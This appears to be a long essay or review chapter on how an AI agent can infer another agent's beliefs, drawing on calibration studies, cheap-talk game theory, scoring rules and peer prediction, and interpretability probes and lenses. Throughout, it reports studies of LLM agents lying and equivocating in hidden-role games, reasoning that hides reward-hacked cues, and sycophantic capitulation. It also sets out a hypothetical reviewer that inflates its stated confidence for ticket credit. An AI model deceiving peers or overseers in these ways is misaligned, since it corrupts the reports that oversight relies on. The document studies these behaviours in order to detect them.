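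Smolin and Wilder point out that a single number, z, could encode any behaviour if the equations were flexible enough. They therefore require that a higher z always makes the action more likely, and they assume that z is the only thing linking a language model's 16 answers to the same case. Adding a second hidden number or allowing a more flexible curve made no detectable difference to the predictions.

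They estimated the equations on some cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They measured accuracy by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. Concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 for highly capable models, and z explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

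In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used the thresholds stated in the prompts instead of estimating a switching point for each one. They fitted the equations to two of the three ways of setting the stakes and predicted choices in the third. They also predicted choices in a domain left out of the fitting, and then combined both tests. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For example, someone who had studied how such a model decides about kidney patients could predict its bets on werewolves, given some of its other answers about the same game.

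A receiver seldom gets 16 answers, so the quality of a single stated probability matters more. For the best models, that probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other available answers. So it is a good measure of what the model will do, which can differ from how likely the model is to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that stated confidence depends more on how firmly a model holds to its answer than on whether the answer is correct.

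For weaker models, the stated number was a poorer summary. Their switching points also shifted with the wording, and they often needed more certainty to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Their choices still varied systematically with z, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. Dennett similarly argues that language forces people to state their convictions more precisely than they hold them. In his example, a waiter asks a diner who has ordered baked beans how many he wants.

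Smolin and Wilder also examined whether a belief belongs to a model in general or to one running copy of it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases per domain five times without giving a number, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two copies of a model can therefore read the same files and reach different beliefs. An operator who wants to know what the reviewer believes can still learn something from a fresh copy, but a copy with the reviewer's reasoning in its context is usually a better guide.

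### When stated beliefs and actions disagree

Two other experiments found that models often act against the probabilities they state. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which Wilder also worked on, models stated a probability in one conversation and made a decision about the same patient in another. The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. In each, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

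If a model's stated probability is the belief behind its decisions, two things should hold whatever its preferences. Its decisions should shift consistently towards diagnosis as the probability rises, and they should contain no information about whether the patient has the condition beyond what is in the probability. Suppose a model states 0.3 for 100 patients and diagnoses 20 of them. If the condition is more common among those 20 than among the other 80, the model used information that its 0.3 left out.

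Decisions contained information beyond the stated probability in all 16 combinations of model and task, though often only a little. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the researchers' error in predicting the patient's condition by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but only by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. Only one combination clearly failed the test of direction.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found larger gaps in seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models how confident they were about future events, then had them bet on a prediction market. No model bet on the side its confidence implied in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models often bet against their stated confidence in a majority of cases. Most of the models could do the sums, since all except Gemma 2 9B always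 chose the favourable side when the market concerned a fair coin.

In another test, the models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool. They generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and for some models it was close to zero. Finally, when the researchers told models that their answers were wrong, the models sometimes gave up high-confidence answers and defended low-confidence ones.

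The market test may overstate the gap. The researchers' sample question about confidence doesn't mention the market price, while the betting question does. The price is evidence of what other forecasters think, so a model could reasonably revise its estimate before it bets. The price difference doesn't explain the results with the search tool, where the second prompt added no evidence about the answer.

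Smolin and Wilder's more favourable results are compatible with these findings, partly because they applied a different standard. In their main test, each prompt has its own switching point, so a model that bets only when it is at least 60% certain still counts as predictable, even if the bet is worth taking at 33%. Pal and colleagues would count some of that model's choices as inconsistent. A receiver that knows this habit can infer the model's belief from its bets, but one that assumes a rational sender will misread them.

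The models also differed in ability. Pal and colleagues tested older models, several of them small, and Smolin and Wilder also found poor coherence in small models. But ability is only part of the explanation. Across the seven models, consistency correlated moderately with task performance (0.51 on average) and weakly with calibration (0.17), and Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. Smolin and Wilder also studied one-off decisions, without a user who pushes back or a long series of moves. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that a model's chosen move could conflict with its stated belief in Regent Chess, a game with hidden information.

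Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap, and suspect that both are true. Stated confidence may be a poor measure of the belief that guides action, or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. An interpretationist can accept either explanation. If some other number predicts the model's actions better than the stated one, that number is its belief. If no number predicts them well, the model has no definite belief on the question.

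### Probability in words and in numbers

The reviewer is more likely to write that a fault is "unlikely" than to give it a probability of 0.07. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to rate 11 such expressions from 0 to 100. The models ranked the words as people do and agreed closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They put "possible" at about 51 on average, compared with 37 in studies of people, and disagreed about it more than any other word. They also tended to rate "unlikely" higher than people do.

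The researchers then gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and asked in a separate query what number the word meant. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. A model that always answered 50 would miss by 25, and four of the smaller models did worse than that. So when two agents run on different models, the receiver may read a word as a different probability than the sender meant.

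The receiver's own opinion can distort its reading too. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models read the same word as a higher probability when they already believed the statement it described. A coding agent that expects the module to work may read "probably safe" as more confident than the sender meant.

A receiver should therefore ask for a number, and it can check whether the number is coherent. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B for the probability that a label applied to a text and, separately, for the probability that it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but their sum was off by 0.12 on average. In 57 of 480 pairs, the model put the statement and its negation on the same side of 0.5. The coding agent could run the same check on the reviewer, without knowing the right answer, by asking how probable it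 is that the module is safe and how probable it is that it isn't.

### What a peer can infer from one message

The models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment had no reason to mislead anyone. This was true even in the Werewolf cases, because the model read the transcript as a player who was not a werewolf and answered questions outside the game. Each question also went to a separate copy of the model that had not seen the other answers, so any agreement between answers did not come from a copy repeating what it had already said.

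The coding agent often has only one message from the reviewer, and the reviewer remembers that message when it answers follow-up questions. Gu and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation for each question because models often try to stay consistent with their earlier answers. If the reviewer writes "safe to deploy" and then says it would recommend release even if a failure cost ten times as much, it may only be trying to be consistent with its first message.

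If the sender is capable and candid, having few answers is a minor problem, because one stated probability is almost as informative as all the other answers together. Candour is harder to establish, and Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not rule out deliberate deception by a sophisticated agent. Suppose a reviewer gets credit for closing tickets and believes the probability that the module is sound is 0.70. It could answer every question, including those about bets and negations, as if it believed the probability was 0.93. Its answers would be perfectly coherent, and the coding agent would infer 0.93.

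An interpretationist can reply that the reviewer's belief depends on everything it does and would do, not only on what it tells the coding agent. If the reviewer would refuse to send its own operator's payments through the module, then 0.70 predicts its behaviour better than 0.93. If it would act in every possible situation like a reviewer whose belief is 0.93, then its belief is 0.93. This reply defends the definition of belief but gives the coding agent little help, because the coding agent sees only a small part of the reviewer's behaviour, and the reviewer chose most of that part.

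An operator is in a much better position, because it can ask separate copies of the reviewer each question privately. The coding agent can look for outputs the reviewer produced for other purposes, such as its commits to a shared repository. If it knows which model the reviewer runs on, it can also give the module and the test log to its own copy of that model and ask for a probability. The answer would show roughly what such a reviewer tends to believe and would not depend on this reviewer's honesty, but it would not reflect anything that only this reviewer had seen.

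## The case for reading messages as moves by an interested sender

Economists start with a sender that has its own interests, like the reviewer that gets credit for closing tickets. In their view, a message reveals what the sender believes only as far as the sender's interests lead it to reveal that belief. A coding agent that takes this view asks what the reviewer gains if the module goes live, and whether the reviewer would have written anything different if it had thought the module was faulty.

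Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, non-binding, and unverifiable. A reviewer's message "safe to deploy" is cheap talk unless the reviewer is penalized for being wrong. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. If the reviewer attaches test results that the coding agent can reproduce, it is making a verifiable disclosure. It can leave out a failed test, but it can't report that test as passed.

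### How much a biased sender can reveal

Suppose the coding agent plans a gradual release and has to decide what share of payments to send through the new module in the first week. The reviewer knows the share that would be best for the coding agent, θ. The coding agent knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The reviewer's operator earns a fee on each payment, so the reviewer prefers a share that is higher than θ by an amount b, its bias. If the coding agent chooses the share a, each side loses the square of the distance between a and the share it prefers:

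Coding agent's loss = (a − θ)²
Reviewer's loss = (a − θ − b)²

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what a sender can convey in problems of this kind by looking for equilibria, in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. In each one, the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true value.

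A bias of 0.1 is enough to rule out exact reports. If the coding agent took the reviewer's number at face value, a reviewer that knew θ was 0.5 would report 0.6. If the coding agent subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the reviewer would report 0.7. A vaguer message can be credible because any exaggeration would then have to be large.

With this bias, the most informative equilibrium has two messages. The reviewer writes "low" if θ is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The coding agent responds with the middle of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, the reviewer would like a share of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. A reviewer that knows θ is 0.25 would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully writes "low". If θ is 0.35, it would like 0.45 and writes "high".

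Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, the notes for an MIT class on cheap talk, shows that the sender's indifference at each cut makes every interval longer than the one below it by four times the sender's bias. With a bias of 0.1, two intervals have lengths of 0.3 and 0.7. Three intervals would have lengths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than the total length of 1 however small x is. With a bias of 0.25, the upper of two intervals would have to be longer than the lower by 1, which leaves no room for the lower one, so at that bias or any larger one the reviewer's messages convey no information.

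The vagueness hurts both sides. Without any message, the coding agent would choose 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average. With two messages it loses 0.031, and with exact reports it would lose nothing. The reviewer's average loss is always higher by b², or 0.01, so the reviewer would also do best if it could make exact reports that the coding agent believed. But the coding agent knows that the reviewer has an incentive to exaggerate once it knows θ, so it wouldn't believe such reports. A binding commitment to report accurately would therefore help both sides.

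The two messages are only an upper limit, since every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling equilibrium". In it, the receiver ignores all messages, so the sender has no reason to put information into them, and the receiver is right to ignore them.

The coding agent learns even less if it only has to decide whether to release a module and the reviewer wants a release regardless of what the review found. If some wording made release more likely, the reviewer would use it for every module, so the wording would carry no information.

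A comparison can still be informative. In an example from Wolitzky's notes, a seller has two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. If the seller says only which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the seller has no reason to lie because it earns the same from either. A coding agent with two candidate modules may learn more by asking a reviewer which is safer than by asking whether each is safe. Wolitzky warns that such equilibria may be fragile. If the reviewer slightly prefers one module for other reasons, that preference may determine its answer.

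The coding agent could also ask two reviewers separately and hold the module back if they disagree. Wolitzky shows that honest reports from both can be an equilibrium if the receiver has a response that both senders like least. Holding the module back is such a response if both reviewers gain from its release. However, this check would miss two reviewers that write "safe" about everything, because they never disagree.

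### What the word "safe" is worth

The coding agent often won't know whether a particular reviewer is strategic. It can allow for this with Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.7 that the reviewer believes the module is safe. An honest reviewer that believes this writes "safe" 90% of the time. One that does not believe it still writes "safe" 20% of the time, through careless wording. If the coding agent is sure that the reviewer is honest, then after reading "safe" it should conclude:

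P(believes | "safe") = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.91

A strategic reviewer writes "safe" whatever it believes. If there is a 30% chance that the reviewer is strategic, the probability of reading "safe" rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93 when the reviewer believes it, and to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44 when it does not. The message now separates the two cases less well:

P(believes | "safe") = (0.7 × 0.93) / (0.7 × 0.93 + 0.3 × 0.44) ≈ 0.83

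The table repeats the calculation for other chances that the reviewer is strategic, and for the message "not safe".

| Chance that the reviewer is strategic | Probability that it believes the module is safe, after "safe" | The same, after "not safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| 60% | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 100% | 0.70 | It never sends this message |

However suspicious the coding agent is, it can fully trust a warning, because only an honest reviewer would send one. This reasoning depends on knowing which outcome would benefit the reviewer. A reviewer whose operator sells a competing module might gain from a delay, in which case the agent should discount its warnings.

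Reading "safe" also raises the coding agent's estimate of the chance that the reviewer is strategic from 30% to 38%, since strategic reviewers send this message more often than honest ones.

All these figures describe what the reviewer believes, and the reviewer may be wrong about the module. How much certainty a release requires depends on how much harm a failure would do. The coding agent also has to estimate the 30%, for example from the reviewer's contract or history.

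### Paying for an honest probability

A receiver that can't tell honest senders from strategic ones may be able to change what the sender gains. Suppose the reviewer reports a probability r that the module is sound, and the coding agent later finds out whether it was. Under the squared-error rule, the reviewer loses (1 − r)² if the module is sound and r² if it is faulty. A reviewer that believes the probability is 0.7 can compare two reports:

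- Reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
- Reporting 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

If the reviewer believes p and reports r, its expected loss is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero only when the reviewer reports exactly what it believes. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

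The rule fails if the reviewer also has a stake in the coding agent's decision. A reviewer who believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 loses only 0.04. If the coding agent releases any module that scores 0.9 or more, and a release is worth 0.05 to the reviewer, the reviewer does better by reporting 0.9. The same is true for every belief between about 0.68 and 0.9. A coding agent that reads "0.9" therefore learns only that the reviewer's belief is anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.9, much as it learned only "high" in the cheap-talk example.

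The coding agent can restore honesty by raising the penalties. If it multiplies them by 100, the same exaggeration carries a penalty of 4 points, far more than the release is worth. The agent needs to know roughly how large the reviewer's stake is to choose the multiplier, and the reviewer's operator has to be able and willing to bear the penalties.

The coding agent must also learn how each module performs. If it never releases modules with low scores, it can never grade the reports that led it to reject them, so a reviewer that gains from blocking a module can do so at no risk. Releasing or thoroughly testing a few randomly chosen low-scoring modules would solve this problem.

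### Paying for claims that nobody can check

Some claims, such as a judgement that the code will be easy to maintain, have no outcome to score. Peer prediction methods instead pay agents according to how their reports relate to one another. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes a 2005 version in which the payer uses each report to forecast a peer's report, then scores that forecast.

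For example, suppose half of all modules are maintainable and each of two reviewers independently forms the right impression 80% of the time. A reviewer with a good impression should expect its peer to share it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A reviewer with a bad impression should expect its peer to have a good one with probability 0.32. The payer therefore treats a report of "good" as a forecast that the peer will write "good" with probability 0.68, and a report of "bad" as a forecast that the peer will write "good" with probability 0.32. Under the squared-error rule, a reviewer with a good impression expects to lose 0.22 if it reports honestly and 0.35 if it lies.

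This works only if the peer is honest and the payer knows the 50% and the 80% in advance. It also fails if the reviewers collude. If both write "good" about every module, each loses only 0.10, less than half of what they lose by being honest.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, removes the need to know these figures. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. If x̄ₖ is the actual share that gave answer k and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the predicted shares, a respondent who answered k and predicted the shares yⱼ scores:

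log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

The first term rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 60% write "good" and everyone predicted 50%, those who wrote "good" earn log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and the others earn log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. The second term rewards accurate predictions.

Reviewers benefit from answering honestly because a reviewer's opinion is also evidence about what others think. Reviewers with a good impression expect more "good" answers than reviewers with a bad one, so they should expect "good" to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. The argument assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and form their impressions independently.

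Mytsyk and colleagues used the score to train a language model to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to giving users the answer they seem to want. For each true-or-false question, they sampled a group of responses, each including a prediction of how the group would answer, and rewarded the responses with the highest scores. The training did not require knowing the correct answers. Afterward, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

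The theory of honest equilibria may not explain this success. Two related scoring methods that also make honesty an equilibrium did not reduce sycophancy, while a simpler method that gives higher scores to rarer answers did. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore conjecture that the higher scores for rarer answers cause the reduction.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a third model, the expert, to compare two participants' answers. The expert estimates the probability of the first participant's answer before and after seeing the second participant's. The second participant earns the increase in log-probability. The expert earns a score under the logarithmic rule, another proper scoring rule.

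In the example of the two reviewers, seeing one "good" raises the expert's probability of a second from 0.5 to 0.68. A match then earns 0.31 and a mismatch earns −0.45, so honest reviewers average about 0.07. Reviewers that always write "good" earn nothing if the expert expects this, since their answers don't change its estimate. If the expert still thinks they are honest, they earn 0.31 every time.

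Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives a higher payoff than honesty if all the models share the same prior beliefs. In an equilibrium, the expert's expectations are correct, so the proof doesn't cover collusion the expert fails to anticipate. They also prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when prior beliefs differ, provided there are many participants and experts with suitably varied beliefs.

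The peer-prediction experiments began with an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier fine-tuning had made deceptive. Training it on peer-prediction scores restored most of its lost truthfulness, even with an expert of only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction also worked as a test of honesty when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. By contrast, models that judged the answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

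Both projects used the scores to change a model's parameters. A coding agent that pays another company's reviewer can't do this, so it has to rely on the reviewer, or the operator that instructs it, responding to the payment. The agent would also need several reviewers that examine the same module without talking to one another. Reviewers that run on the same model may share its blind spots, and a wrong answer that they all give for the same reason can score as well as a right one.

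### What agents do when misleading pays

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied deception between language-model agents in 1,100 games of Among Us, a game with hidden roles. Most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and the rest are impostors who kill crewmates and try to avoid being voted out. Each game had four to eight players, all using the open-weight model Llama 3.2. Another model, Gemini, then labelled the deceptive statements.

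Outright lies made up 2.2% of these statements. In 91.2%, the speaker equivocated, for example by admitting they were near the scene but claiming not to have seen much. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, though those games probably also contained more talk. No type of deception reliably predicted which side won.

An agent that misleads in this way leaves few false statements for a receiver to catch. A reviewer might write that it "found no blocking issues in the areas examined" and never mention that it skipped the payment code. But vague wording is weak evidence of deception, since language models also hedge when they aren't concealing anything. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training may push models from falsehood towards ambiguity. They did not test whether a reader could identify the impostors from their words.

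Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, tested this using Mafia, also called Werewolf. They ran 35 games with ten GPT-4o agents, two of them secretly mafia, and compared these with 28 games between people. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript up to the end of a given day, with the roles of voted-out players left out, and named the two players it thought were mafia. The table shows its success across all days.

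| | Games between language models | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafia player | 52% | 59% |
| Chance of doing so by guessing | 38% | 40% |
| Named both | 8% | 13% |
| Chance of doing so by guessing | 2% | 3% |

The evidence is thin for Kao and colleagues' conclusion that language models deceive better than people. The standard error of the difference between 52% and 59% is about 7 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. On day 4, the detector did better on the models (78%) than on the people (62.5%), although only 17 games lasted that long. The transcripts also differed in length, with the models' messages averaging 110 words and the people's averaging six.

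The results are better evidence of how little a reader can learn from a short exchange. After one day of talk between language models, the detector named at least one mafia player in 31% of games, which is no better than guessing. It improved as the games went on, partly because it had more talk to read, but also because it could see how players voted and rule out anyone the mafia had killed overnight. After three such killings, a guesser who ruled out the victims would succeed about 52% of the time, and the study's figure for guessing doesn't account for this. A coding agent with a single message from a reviewer is closer to the detector's position on the first day than on the fourth. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo are old models, and newer ones may be better at both deception and detection.

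Agents can also mislead one another about their plans. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini compete for shared resources in a game. Each turn, an agent could tell its neighbours whom it would attack next, if anyone. They compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents did on the next turn.

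Agents' declarations proved false 44% of the time when the instructions did not mention lying and 65% of the time when they permitted it. Most of the false declarations were threats that the agent either did not carry out or carried out against a different target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations. When agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been, they lied about as often overall but broke promises of peace less often.

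Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, so the 44% includes cases where agents meant what they said and then changed their minds. An agent has good reason to call off a declared attack if it sees the target build up its forces. Permission to lie would not by itself make honest agents change their plans more often, so the rise of 21 percentage points is better evidence of deliberate deception than the 44%. But a changed plan misleads a receiver as much as a lie does if the receiver needs to know what a neighbour will do next.

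### Whether language models follow their incentives

The economists' method predicts what a sender will write from what it stands to gain. Critics can object that a language model may not pursue the gains its prompt describes. Models also write messages that differ from their private views when nobody has given them a reason to.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Sobel and Crawford's game. Eight models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, saw a number between 0 and 1, their bias and the payoffs, and sent a message to a receiver. According to the theory, a sender with a bias of 0.12 can credibly convey only which of two intervals contains the number. On a scale where 0 means the messages reveal nothing about the number and 1 means they reveal it completely, this two-interval equilibrium scores 0.18. The models scored 0.82 on average, excluding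 one that often ignored the required format.

The models typically stated the number they saw plus their bias, instead of being vague. A model that saw 0.50 and had a bias of 0.12 would write 0.62. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference. The newer reasoning models could often state the correct intervals when the prompt told them how many there were, so inability doesn't explain their behaviour.

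The models had nothing to gain from vagueness here, so this result doesn't show that the theory fails. The researchers had fitted the receiver, a statistical program, to each model's messages, so it subtracted the bias. Against this receiver, a sender with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.014 on average if it reveals everything and 0.050 if it reveals only which of the two intervals applies. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness would benefit them. People also reveal more than the theory predicts in laboratory versions of the game.

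The models' habit still supports part of the economists' advice, because the models did shift their reports toward their own interests. A receiver that took the reported 0.62 at face value would have chosen exactly what the sender wanted, while one that knew the bias could have recovered the 0.50.

Results from small models support the objection more strongly. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played ten-round games in pairs, choosing between two actions each round. Without messages, the models changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time on average, and two of them, Qwen and Granite, did so more than 90% of the time. This happened even in a game where one action gave a higher payoff whatever the partner did. An observer who knew only the payoffs would have predicted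 these models' behaviour badly.

When each player could send one sentence before acting, the rate fell to 18.9%. It fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 8 for Falcon. The messages were cheap talk and changed no payoffs, but they also led the models to cooperate more often, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns more in any single round by defecting. The text such agents have just read and written can affect their choices more than the payoffs do.

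Supporters of the strategic view can reply that the interests that matter may be the operator's rather than the points in a prompt. Operators choose the model, write its instructions and keep the versions that earn them money, so a reviewer can produce messages that serve its operator without working out any payoff itself. Training can have a similar effect. Mytsyk and colleagues note that human raters often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree. A coding agent can guard against such agreement by asking for the review without revealing that it hopes to release the module today.

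## The case for looking inside the agent or recording its beliefs

A strategic reviewer can write "safe to deploy" whatever it believes, and make its answers to follow-up questions fit that message. Because even a private answer is an output, supporters of inspection conclude that an observer should get closer to the state that produced the message. The observer could read the text the model writes before it answers, or use the model's activations to estimate what it represents. The agents' builders could also have each agent keep a written record of its beliefs, or have agents pass internal state to one another instead of text.

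### What a model writes before it answers

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, but a peer sees only the answer. If a reviewer's chain of thought included "two tests failed, but the ticket has to close today", anyone who could read it would hardly need to infer the reviewer's beliefs from its message. Reading the chain of thought works only if it is faithful, meaning that it mentions what led to the answer.

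To test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the answers. They select the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

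Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. Hints that invited the model to agree with a user were among those mentioned least, at 53.9%. These figures are approximate, because the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three different ways.

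A keyword search found models acknowledging hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. Reasoning texts are usually longer, which gives a keyword more chances to appear, but the gap is still a problem for a coding agent that sees only the answer.

Training can also teach a model to use a cue without mentioning it. Young reports that Chen and colleagues studied models that had learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning, and found that the models admitted doing so in under 2% of cases. If an operator trains a reviewing model by rewarding it for closing tickets, the model's reasoning text may never mention tickets. Other researchers reply that reasoning text can omit some causes of an answer and still help a monitor catch dangerous behaviour.

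Reasoning text is more informative when the task is hard. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning text of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with estimates of the final answer computed from the models' activations. On easy questions that mainly required recall, these estimates identified the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could. The models kept producing text that read like deliberation after they had settled on an answer. On hard science questions, the text tracked the activations much more closely.

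When a model's reasoning text showed a change of mind, the change was usually real. Passages where the model backtracked or had a sudden insight appeared almost only in responses where the activations also showed a large shift. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other evidence that reasoning text tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. A reviewer working through a difficult concurrency bug is therefore more likely to reveal what it thinks than one that immediately recognises a familiar pattern.

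Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning. If they cut the reasoning short and the answer stays the same, the model did not need the rest. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) adds another test, in which researchers insert an error into the reasoning and check whether the model carries it forward.

### Probes and lenses

An internal readout is an estimate of what a language model represents, computed from its activations. These are the numbers that each layer produces at each position in the text. In the small model Qwen3-4B, each layer produces 2,560 numbers per position.

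A linear probe turns the list into an estimate of one particular fact. To build a probe for whether a module is sound, an operator would:

1. run the reviewer on many modules that it already knows to be sound or faulty;
2. record the activations h at one layer, just before the reviewer starts its reply;
3. find the weights w and the constant b that make the formula below match the known answers as closely as possible;
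4. test the formula on modules it has not used for fitting.

P(sound) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ converts log-odds to a probability. For example, with three activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.6, and a constant of 0.2, the sum is 1.3 and the probability is 0.79. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the module, but not that the model uses that information.

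A lens needs no labelled examples and produces words. At its last layer, a model multiplies its activations by a fixed matrix to give every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a score for being the next one. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. Earlier layers encode information differently from the last one, so the result is often gibberish.

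In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the last layer, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts, which gave a matrix J for that layer. The lens multiplies the activations by J before it applies the usual final step:

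lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the model's output matrix, norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to one. The top words on the list are the ones the activations tend to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

The lens showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticing a bug in code it had been asked to read. In another model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". An operator could look for such words while its reviewer writes "safe to deploy".

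The researchers describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that a single token can express, so it could pick up "bug" but might miss "fails at the end of the month". Anthropic reports that when the researchers prevented Claude from using the representations that the lens reads, the model still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. Much of what a model does therefore happens outside those representations.

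### Agents that give in to a wrong majority

Suppose the reviewer drops its objection to a module after three other agents say the module is safe. The reviewer may now believe them, or it may still have doubts that it no longer states. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tried to distinguish these cases using internal readouts.

Their first attempt used multiple-choice questions. When an agent stated the majority's letter instead of its original one, they checked whether its activations still ranked the original letter first. This happened in only about 6% of cases, which would suggest that the agents had been sincerely persuaded if the readout worked. To test the readout, they had a coordinator tell agents which letter to report regardless of their own answer. These agents' preferred and stated letters were known to differ, yet the readout ranked the preferred letter first in 0 of 1,000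 cases. Because the readout failed to detect this known difference, the 6% figure was not evidence of sincere persuasion.

Ni and Zou then looked for an unstated premise instead of the answer. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model first has to work out that the country is Spain. Each agent completed such a statement alone. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. Nobody in the conversation mentioned Spain. Ni and Zou used only facts that the model knew, between 3% and 9% of those available, and fixed the hypotheses and the layers to read before collecting the test data.

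As the agent began its second answer, the Jacobian lens ranked all the tokens in the model's vocabulary (at least 128,000). The readout score is the share of readings with the original premise in the top 100, minus the same share for an unrelated entity. A score of 0 means the premise and the unrelated entity ranked in the top 100 equally often. In a second version, Ni and Zou replaced the agent's earlier answer in the transcript with the words "answer submitted". The table shows the scores of agents that gave in.

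| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Premise score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Premise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

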